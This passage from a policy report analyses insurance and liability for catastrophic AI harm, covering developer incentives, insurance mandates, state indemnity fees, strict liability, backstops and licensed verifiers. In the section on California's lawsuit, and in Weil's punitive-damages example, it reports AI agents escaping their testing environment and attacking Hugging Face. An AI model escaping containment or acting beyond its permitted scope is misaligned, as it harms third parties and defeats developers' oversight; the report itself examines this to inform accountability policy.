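Trout adds that much of a young developer's value lies in its software, name and staff. Creditors cannot easily sell the first two after a catastrophe, and the staff can leave for a competitor because California does not enforce non-compete agreements. Developers have also promised much of their future income to others. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and about $895 billion of future spending commitments, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Paying a $200 billion judgment would take about three years of revenue at that rate, even if Anthropic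 had no costs.

The figures in the table also depend on a court holding OpenAI liable every time. If victims could prove OpenAI's responsibility in only one case out of ten, a precaution against a $20 billion harm would be worth $2 million a year to the owners instead of $20 million. Trout expects proof to be especially difficult when many AI agents from different companies cause the harm together. More insurance would not solve this problem, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes.

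Owners do not make every decision. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the voting power in most shareholder votes through a share that carries no right to profits, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the directors. The company must also by law weigh the public benefit against shareholders' profits. These arrangements could lead the company to take more care than the table implies, if the trustees and founders use their power that way.

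### Why a rich developer may still take too little care

Trout argued in 2024 that developers were partly judgment-proof (unable to pay all the damages they might owe) and that this was a main reason to require them to buy insurance. A year later he tested the idea by asking which developers could survive a $20 billion liability. He was sure that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, thought that most start-ups could not, and was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which investors then valued at $300 billion and $60 billion. Both are now much richer, and a $20 billion liability would probably not bankrupt either.

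To his surprise, Trout concluded that other problems matter more than a lack of assets. He asks readers whether OpenAI's chief executive would behave much differently if the company had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and expects them to say no. This reasoning also weakens the case for insurance. If setting aside $20 billion would not change what OpenAI does, the much smaller premium for $20 billion of cover would not either. At a 1 in 1,000 chance of a full loss, that premium would be $20 million a year before loadings. An insurer could therefore affect such a company only through the conditions it set.

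The best supported of Trout's other reasons is the race for market share. Competition rewards a developer for reducing false answers, because that attracts customers, but not for making a once-in-a-century disaster less likely. The developer cannot show customers the benefit of that work, and may lose them to a competitor that released its model three months earlier. Trout cites news stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, which has an interest in looking careful, similarly says in its filing that it may delay or withhold a model for more testing, and that doing so could hurt its competitive position.

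Competition does not always stop developers from slowing down. Anthropic has delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*). But in June the company had suggested a slowdown in AI development only if its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce it, as Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports. A company that asks for rules binding its competitors presumably thinks that being careful alone would put it at a disadvantage. Trout adds that safety research is expensive and that competitors can copy the results, which gives each developer a reason to let someone else pay for it.

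He also worries about the industry's shared reputation. An accident like Three Mile Island could turn the public against all AI, and the careless developer would bear only part of the damage. If it lost $300 billion in value and its competitors lost $700 billion, it would have ignored 70% of the industry's loss when deciding how careful to be. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst counts tighter regulation among the costs of AI failures, and regulation tends to apply to every developer. But companies with a shared reputation also have a reason to police one another, as nuclear operators did through their safety institute. Customers may also learn to tell developers apart, which would reduce the problem because an accident would send business to the careful ones.

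Overconfidence is harder to judge. Suppose five developers estimate the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.2%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 3.8%, and the true chance is 2%. Their average estimate is correct, but the developer with the 0.2% estimate will build fastest and may come to lead the industry, even though its estimate is only a tenth of the true risk. Economists call this the winner's curse. An insurer would base that developer's premium on the insurer's estimate of the risk, not the founders'.

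The statements of today's AI leaders do not fully fit the theory. Trout himself cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the chance of human extinction above 10%. People who say such things and continue to build AI are aware of the danger, but they may still be overconfident about their ability to manage it, or believe that a less careful company would otherwise build the same technology first.

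Trout's last worry is that developers expect a government rescue. Their failure would hurt the chip makers, builders and power companies to which they have promised hundreds of billions of dollars, which is the usual argument for a bailout. But little suggests that they can count on one. A federal court stopped the Department of War from treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in retaliation, according to AllMind, and California is suing OpenAI. If the government did step in but only paid the victims and let the company fail, shareholders would still lose everything, so the prospect of such a rescue would not make them less careful.

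### Businesses that use AI

CSIS warns that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI, and supports this by comparing them with the sanctions of 2012, when the United States and Europe stopped most tankers from carrying Iranian oil by cutting off their insurance. Nearly all major ports turn away uninsured tankers. But customers and landlords are much less likely to check whether a company's liability policy excludes AI, so a business can lose its cover for AI and carry on as before. Insurers seem to expect this, as 86% of underwriters at Lloyd's thought their customers' use of AI would increase over the next two to three years.

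Slower adoption is sometimes better. Suppose an accounting firm is considering an AI tool that would save it $200,000 a year but carry a 1% annual chance of a $5 million claim, or $50,000 a year on average. Without insurance, the tool would still save an average of $150,000 a year, so the firm should use it unless a $5 million claim would ruin the business. A second tool carries the same risk but saves only $30,000 a year. A firm with free silent cover would use it because its insurer would pay any claims. An uninsured firm would turn it down, which is the better outcome because claims would exceed savings by an average of $20,000 a year.

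Adoption suffers mainly when firms give up the first tool because they could not survive the one bad year in a hundred. These are mostly small firms, since a company with $500 million of its own money can carry the risk itself.

A business that knows it is uninsured could demand better terms from its AI supplier. This has happened with copyright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to pay if someone sues a customer over intellectual property, and Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing discloses indemnities with no upper limit. But the standard promises do not cover injury, discrimination, defamation or fraud, and the suppliers do not guarantee how well their models will perform. Even very large customers told CSIS's sources that they accept terms from AI suppliers that they would refuse from anyone else, because only a few companies sell the best models.

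Copyright may be a special case, because the supplier chose the training data and the customer had no way to check it. Both can reduce the risk of injuries and discrimination, but the supplier, as the stronger side, has left most of that risk with the customer. Customers can still run their own tests before they rely on a model, though no survey yet shows whether the exclusions have led more of them to do so.

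A firm that does not know about an exclusion will neither run extra tests nor ask for better terms. Few small businesses are likely to understand their position. The head of the AI insurer Testudo told S&P Global that even many insurers do not realise they could be liable for injuries that AI causes.

### What California wants OpenAI to pay

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face that July. He also accuses the company of deceiving the public about safety, according to *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026). Bonta insists that OpenAI cannot blame its software. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying, "OpenAI is responsible." OpenAI replied that it has improved its safety since the summer.

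In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta asks the court to order OpenAI to remove the danger, change its conduct and pay penalties. Penalties go to public authorities, so they would not compensate Hugging Face for its losses. Hugging Face or its insurers will bear those losses unless they recover the money from OpenAI separately.

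OpenAI would have to pay the penalties itself however much insurance it had, because California's Insurance Code forbids insurers to pay penalties or restitution when the attorney general brings an unfair competition case, as Bonta has. The rule is sensible for the same reason that policies exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and it keeps insurance from weakening OpenAI's motive to avoid a repeat. That motive may still be small, since a penalty of $1 billion would be about 0.1% of the company's value in March. An injunction that restricted how OpenAI tests its models could cost it much more. It would work rather like an insurer's conditions, except that a court would impose it after the accident.

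Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped their testing environment, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. If this is right, the harm came from a model that OpenAI was still developing and had not sold, so an insurer that examined only the products on sale would have missed the risk. The incident also supports Trout's view that customers do little to discipline a developer over such accidents, since they did not make ChatGPT worse for its buyers.

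### What a premium would add to other evidence

Model evaluations, which test what a model can do, are one of several existing sources of information about how dangerous a developer's work is. They may show that a model can find flaws in software or give useful advice on making a weapon, but they do not show how often someone will use that ability or how much harm would follow. An insurer has to account for all of this in a single premium, and it loses money if it gets the premium badly wrong.

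The Stanford AI Index recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, 55% more than the year before, according to CSIS. Part of that rise must come from the growing use of AI, and a false answer from a chatbot counts the same as a death. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, but that total is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the others were. Claims records would at least show what each incident cost, though they would leave out any that led to no claim.

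Lawsuits put a price on harm and can force companies to hand over documents that they would never publish. By Testudo's count, the number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025. But lawsuits come after the damage and often settle before the evidence is public. They also depend more on what the law covers than on how dangerous something is; the largest payment so far, for example, was for copying books.

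Anthropic's shares have traded since November, and their price is a current, public measure of what investors think of the company. However, a 1% chance of losing the whole company within a year should lower the price by only about 1%, which is hard to detect in a share that rose 17% on its first day. Shareholders also cannot lose more than they invested. A disaster that does $3 trillion of harm and one that does $30 trillion would both leave them with nothing, so the price does not reflect the difference.

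Insurance has the same defect at a much lower level, because a policy stops paying at its limit. In the table, two developers each hold a $300 million policy that doesn't exclude catastrophes. They are equally likely to lose a copyright case that would use up the whole limit, but one is a hundred times as likely as the other to cause a $1 trillion disaster.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
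| Yearly chance of the copyright loss | 3% | 3% |
| Yearly chance of the disaster | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Insurer's expected claims a year | About $9 million | About $12 million |
| Expected harm from the disaster a year | $100 million | $10 billion |

The second developer is a hundred times as dangerous and would pay about a third more. If the policies excluded catastrophes, as most policies probably do, both developers would pay the same. Observers could therefore learn a good deal about copyright risk, but almost nothing about catastrophe risk, from premiums for the kind of cover that developers can buy today. To learn about catastrophe risk, they would need someone to sell cover that applies only above a high threshold, such as cover for losses between $10 billion and $20 billion, a layer that copyright claims would rarely reach.

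Even then, outsiders could learn from the price only if they could see it. Regulators publish what American nuclear operators pay for liability cover, but an AI developer's policy is a private contract. The Financial Times's sources disagreed about how much cover OpenAI had, and none of the reports includes what it paid.

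## Proposals to create a working AI insurance market

The largest standalone AI policies on sale pay up to $50 million, so no insurer has yet had to price the risk of an AI catastrophe. Several authors have proposed ways to create a market that insures larger losses. The proposals differ on who must take part, who provides the cover and who pays when that cover runs out.

| Design | Who must take part | Losses covered | Limit | Who provides the cover | Who bears the rest |
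|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad mandate | Many developers and businesses that use AI | Mostly small, frequent harms | About $100 million | Almost any insurer, including a firm's own captive | The firm, then its victims |
| Narrow mandate | A few leading developers | Named catastrophes | $2 billion or more | A mutual or a compulsory pool of insurers | The developer, then its victims |
| State indemnity | Developers that train very large models | Disasters too big for insurers | None stated | The government | The government |
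| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | Developers of advanced AI | Harm their systems cause | None stated | Private insurers | The developer, then its victims |
| Layered backstop | Insurers and developers | One failure that hits thousands of firms | Perhaps tens of billions of dollars | Insurers, then the industry as a whole | The government |

### A large policy for a few developers

Trout compares the two mandates and recommends the narrow one. His employer, AIUC, could gain from any mandate, though it did not pay for this research.

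Trout expects that, under the broad mandate, insurers would compete for customers, guess at a price and correct it as claims came in. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed. The richest developers would buy from their own captive insurers, which would do little to question the parent company's plans. Businesses would at least learn whether they had AI cover, because insurers would hurry to exclude AI risks from ordinary policies and sell cover for them separately.

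The narrow mandate would apply only to the few companies building the most advanced models. Their policies could not exclude the failure of critical infrastructure, harm from biological or nuclear weapons, or disasters caused by large numbers of AI agents. The companies could not use captive insurers to meet the mandate, and their insurers would need a rating of A or better from AM Best.

No such policy exists today. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with a typical 0.05% to 0.5% for cyber cover. He expects no cover to be available beyond about $500 million, so a badly prepared mandate could stop AI development. Similarly, some small landfill companies closed after 1985 partly because they could not find the insurance that the law required.

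Trout proposes that the government create a seller of AI insurance. It would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did, and threaten to set up a joint underwriting association if they failed. In such an association, insurers must pool their money to cover a risk they would rather avoid. Trout prefers a mutual because it returns surplus premiums to its members and they all gain from safety research.

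At an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the cover, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That could ruin a small developer, so Trout suggests scaling the required cover to the size of a developer's operations if the mandate extends to such firms. Starting the mutual would be harder than paying the premiums. If five developers each paid $150 million a year, they would need almost three years to collect $2 billion. Until then, they would have to buy reinsurance or commit in advance to paying more if an accident happened. Waste companies abandoned a similar plan in the 1980s because large and small firms could not agree on contributions. The leading AI developers are fewer and much richer than those companies, but they compete fiercely with one another.

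The limit is the weaker part of the design, because a mutual that can lose only $2 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a $200 billion disaster than a $2 billion one. The mandate would therefore make catastrophes less likely mainly if the mutual inspected developers and set conditions.

### Can insurers judge whether a model is safe?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to copy cyber insurers and set premiums by a company's size and industry, which would give developers no reward for safety work. Companies hide most AI failures, and the public ones are an unrepresentative sample that soon goes out of date. Assessing a model also takes expertise that few insurers have, and an insurer competing for customers in a growing market will be reluctant to pay for it. They add that AI losses are spread over many kinds of policy, which gives an insurer less chance to build that expertise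 in one place.

This argument is strong against the broad mandate, because the premium on a small policy would not cover expert testing, as cyber insurers have found. It is weaker against the narrow mandate, because a tenth of a $120 million premium would pay for a team of engineers to examine a single developer. Trout adds that even a crude premium based on the scale of deployment would discourage developers from releasing models too fast and too widely.

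A mutual would need engineers who understand these models, and most such engineers work for the developers. Nuclear operators lend staff to their safety institute, and Trout suggests that AI developers could do the same for a mutual. AI developers may be less willing than nuclear operators, because a visiting engineer from a competitor would see trade secrets worth far more than the premium.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose using test results instead of accident records to price insurance. Suppose two AI agents each handle a million customer requests a year, and a costly mistake causes an average loss of $500. If one agent makes such a mistake once in 10,000 test requests and the other once in 100,000, their expected claims are $50,000 and $5,000 a year. An insurer could quote different prices before either agent had harmed a customer. The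 method suits frequent, small mistakes. A failure that happens once in a billion requests would probably never appear in the tests, however large the damage.

Insurers could also require customers to pass an audit against a published standard. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test the new electrical equipment that was causing fires. AIUC's standard already works this way, with tests by an outside firm every quarter. Other insurers carry the risk on AIUC's policies, so AIUC may lose less than they do if its standard is too lenient. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers can rely on existing frameworks, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. That would keep one seller's standard from becoming the standard for the whole market.

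*Underwriting the Agent Economy* has 37 authors. Four work for AIUC, and others work for the broker Aon and the insurers QBE and Generali. These companies could all profit from a larger AI insurance market. Researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic are also among the authors. Most of the 37 did not necessarily endorse every claim in the paper.

Schwarcz and Wolff want lawmakers to require incident reports, audits and tests directly. Trout replies that a government agency would face the same shortage of expertise as insurers. That is true, but an agency can order a developer to hand over information, while an insurer can only ask for it or refuse to sell coverage. Compulsory tests would also give insurers some of the evidence they lack.

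### The government as the insurer

Some AI disasters would cost more than any private policy would cover. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government promise to pay for these disasters and that it charge developers a fee each time they train a model above a certain size. If experts put the chance that a new model will cause a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000, the fee for training it would be $100 million.

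The government would get the probabilities from a regular survey of independent experts and of the developers themselves. Developers have an obvious reason to understate the danger, so the survey would use a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give it. The rule pays people whose answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

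*score = log (actual share giving the answer ÷ average predicted share)*

If 30% of experts say that the risk exceeds 1 in 1,000 and the group's average prediction (a geometric mean) was 20%, each of those experts scores log(30 ÷ 20), or about 0.41. The others score log(70 ÷ 80), or about −0.13. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will therefore expect that answer to be more common than the group predicts, and can expect to earn the most by giving it.

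The payments may still be small compared with the fee a developer would save by lying. Trout suggests ignoring each developer's own answers when setting its fee. A developer could then gain nothing by understating its own risk, but might be tempted to overstate its competitors' risk. He would also fine developers who agreed on their answers in advance.

The survey can be wrong even if respondents answer honestly. The proposed questions are about models of a given size, so if none of them covers a particular developer's safeguards, a careful company and a careless one would pay the same fee for models of the same size. Trout makes the same complaint about the government's indemnity fee for nuclear power, which depended only on a plant's maximum output.

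The fees would help to pay for safety research. Each developer would choose projects to support, and the government would add money according to a formula that favours projects with many backers:

*total funding = (√first contribution + √second contribution + …)²*

A project that gets $4 million from one developer receives no government money. If four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million. This gives competitors a reason to pay for research that helps them all, though the government must watch for one company posing as several.

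China has come closer to state support, with the different aim of getting companies to adopt AI and other favoured technologies faster. In March 2026 four of its government bodies issued guidelines that call for a national system of reserves to back insurance for these technologies, CSIS reports.

### Liability before insurance

A company that cannot be made to pay for harm has no reason to insure against it. For this reason, Weil and Arnold (2025) warned a California working group that insurance, which the group had recommended, probably will not work without liability. American law generally makes a victim prove that the developer was careless. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes that developers of advanced AI be liable even if they were careful, and that legislatures require them to carry insurance.

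Writing in Noema, Weil accepts that this will not deter the worst disasters, because the damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible policy. He proposes that courts also award punitive damages when a disaster almost happens. Suppose an AI agent escapes during a test and does $5 million of damage. If one such escape in a thousand would lead to a $1 trillion disaster, each escape carries an average of $1 billion in harm for which no court could collect damages. The court would add that $1 billion to the $5 million as punitive damages.

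Trout objects that American courts have never used punitive damages in this way and that doing so may be unconstitutional. The sum would also depend on a guess by a judge or jury. If they thought that one escape in 100,000 would end in disaster, the punitive damages would fall to $10 million. A developer facing that much uncertainty might spend its money on lawyers. Weil, in turn, argues against Trout's fee in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, saying that it is hard to tell in advance how much each of a developer's actions adds to the risk, and easier to trace harm to a particular system afterwards. Both methods need somebody to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but a court would at least have a real incident to examine.

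Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could hurt the people it should protect by making insurance against injury very expensive. This is a serious concern for customers, who would pay for that insurance through higher prices, but it matters less for people who bought nothing and would be harmed in a catastrophe.

Who is liable also affects whether insurers will sell cover. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on risks from AI, would make every advanced AI developer in the chain behind a model liable for the full amount of a catastrophe. An insurer would then have to worry about the finances of its customer's suppliers, as pollution insurers did at Superfund dumps. Trout would make one developer solely liable, which would make the risk easier to price but leave victims with nobody else to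 sue.

Trout would also cap that liability. Without a cap, he argues, premiums would be prohibitive, and liability beyond $200 billion would hardly make developers more careful. He wrote this in 2024 and wanted the cap well above what developers could pay. Anthropic is now worth far more than $200 billion, so a cap at that level might protect its owners from losses they would otherwise work to avoid.

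Developers have asked for more protection than that. According to PPC Land, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would shield developers from civil liability when their models are used to kill or seriously injure 100 or more people, or do at least $1 billion of property damage. Trout's cap comes with strict liability and compulsory insurance, so victims could collect up to a high limit. The danger is that legislators will adopt the cap without the other two. An insurance mandate might add to the pressure to limit liability, because insurers would want that too. But Trout cites a study of the American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s that found insurers had surprisingly little influence.

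Congress was considering wider AI liability by the autumn of 2026. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Trump administration also supports using liability to enforce AI safety, according to Eastland (2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). None of these measures appears to require insurance, but any of them could make developers want it more. The European Union, by contrast, withdrew its proposed AI liability law in July 2025.

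### Better records and clearer policies

In September 2026, CSIS published a plan by Gregory Allen that does not include a mandate. Allen proposes a national database of AI incidents, a working group on exclusions, a layered federal backstop and licences for private bodies that check AI systems. The non-profit Fathom, which devised the idea for those bodies, paid for the research.

The database would come first because the other steps need its figures. Allen models it on the reporting system NASA has run for American aviation since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send tens of thousands of reports a year because NASA removes their names and they get some protection from punishment. NIST would run a similar voluntary system for AI, and Congress would require reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. Even Schwarcz and Wolff support compulsory reporting.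 Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that gives leading developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

Allen thinks companies can share reports of AI incidents more safely than reports of cyber incidents, since a report that a chatbot invented a medical code wouldn't help an attacker. A report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face would, however. Insurers would also need to know how often people use each system, because a list of incidents doesn't show whether a hundred failures occurred among a thousand users or ten million.

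The working group would bring together state insurance regulators and federal officials. It would recommend how broad AI exclusions should be, identify what businesses can no longer insure, and set a date by which insurers must say whether each policy covers AI. Lloyd's introduced a similar requirement for cyber risk from 2019. Allen accepts that a deadline would lead to some new exclusions, but expects insurers to sell replacement cover once buyers can see what their policies exclude. The case of the French supermarkets that lost their food in October 2026 suggests that many buyers will not check.

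Some scholars think the market needs little help. CSIS cites Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and expect separate cover to develop as it did for cyber risk. That seems plausible for a chatbot's mistakes but less so for a catastrophe, because cyber insurers still exclude or limit cover for the worst cyber losses.

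### Who would pay for a $50 billion loss?

Suppose five equally large developers lead the industry, and a model from one of them shuts down several power grids. A court holds that developer liable for all $50 billion of harm, but the developer can pay only $30 billion before it fails. The table compares two designs under assumed limits. In the narrow mandate, the five developers own a mutual that pays the first $2 billion, and they share its cost equally. In the layered backstop, ordinary insurers pay the first $500 million, the five developers split the next $20 billion equally, and the government pays the rest without charging for it.

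| Who bears the loss | Narrow mandate | Layered backstop |
|---|---|---|
| The responsible developer | $30.4 billion | $4 billion |
| Its four competitors together | $1.6 billion | $16 billion |
| Outside insurers | Nothing | $0.5 billion |
| The government | Nothing | $29.5 billion |
| Victims | $18 billion | Nothing |

(Nobody has proposed firm limits for AI. CSIS presents $500 million and an industry layer in the low tens of billions as a sketch from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, but Trout and colleagues give $500 million and $13 billion as the layers for nuclear power, and call their AI version illustrative.)

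The backstop pays every victim in full, but it cuts the responsible developer's loss by 87% and saves it from bankruptcy. Each competitor's share rises from $0.4 billion to $4 billion, which gives competitors ten times as much financial incentive to inspect one another. The government has the most to lose and so the most reason to monitor developers, but it needs legal authority to inspect them and set conditions.

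Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a third arrangement, shared residual liability, in which competitors pay whatever the responsible developer cannot. If lawmakers added this to the narrow mandate, the four competitors would also pay the missing $18 billion, or $4.5 billion each. Victims would receive full compensation, the responsible developer would still lose $30.4 billion, and its competitors would have good reason to watch it. These incentives are better in theory than those in either column, but a careful developer might owe billions for an accident it had no power to prevent, and the bill could bankrupt a smaller developer.

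Allen says that the backstop would cost nothing if it never had to pay. The federal budget would indeed lose nothing, but developers could become less careful once they expected to lose $4 billion instead of $30 billion. Trout and colleagues reply that the government would probably rescue victims anyway, and that by promising early it can demand security measures, disclosure and a premium in return. If the chance of the disaster were 1 in 1,000 a year, the fair charge for the government's layer would be about $29.5 million a year for that developer. A developer with a tenth of that risk should pay about $3 million. The government could also give insurers summaries of the results of its secret tests of whether models help people build weapons, since no private company could run those tests.

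Investors could take part of the risk through catastrophe bonds, as they do for Pool Re. The interest rate they demanded would be a public price for catastrophe risk, which no private policy provides. AI Frontiers points out that investors normally rely on records of past losses, and AI has hardly any. Investors would also know much less about a developer's models than the developer does. Even in cyber insurance, where insurers have claims records, such bonds provide only about 0.5% of the cover.

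### Private inspectors and public rules

Fathom devised independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government would license to check AI systems against set standards. Connecticut passed the first law providing for them in June 2026. The state can license up to five from July 2027, and a company that passes the check can use the result as evidence if someone sues it. A bill in Ohio would go further and presume that a verified company was not liable, unless the victim had clear and convincing evidence of misconduct such as hiding a known risk.

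Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft in June that would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire a licensed verifier to check them every six months. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that they have since introduced part of it as a bill, which would require independent audits and public reports. Senators have separately discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

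Weil compares the verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2007–08 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds, so they could shop around for a generous one. CSIS answers that verifiers would need a public licence and that the state bills bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules help, but a verifier would still want its customers to come back. A regulator could remove that motive by assigning verifiers to companies. Insurers have a better reason to be strict, because they pay if they are wrong. But if a verifier's approval also protected a company from lawsuits, insurers would pay fewer claims and have less reason to check the verifier's work.

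Private rules can also displace public ones. CSIS concedes that insurers answer only to their owners and need not consider harm that never becomes a claim, but argues that they often act years before Congress does. Trout adds that insurers sometimes prepare the way for public rules, as American car insurers did when they lobbied to make airbags compulsory. He also argues that a single dominant insurer could hold safety back if developers are liable only when they are careless. Courts often judge carelessness by the industry's usual practice, so the insurer would gain by keeping the industry's standards low. Trout therefore wants strict liability alongside any mutual.

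Public rules are still light. California's September 2025 law makes large developers report their risks and safeguards but caps penalties at $1 million, as Schwarcz and Wolff note. Illinois and New York require outside audits without licensing the auditors or giving the results any legal effect. Connecticut's experiment may produce better evidence than any of these laws, because the state university is required by law to evaluate it and recommend whether to make it permanent.
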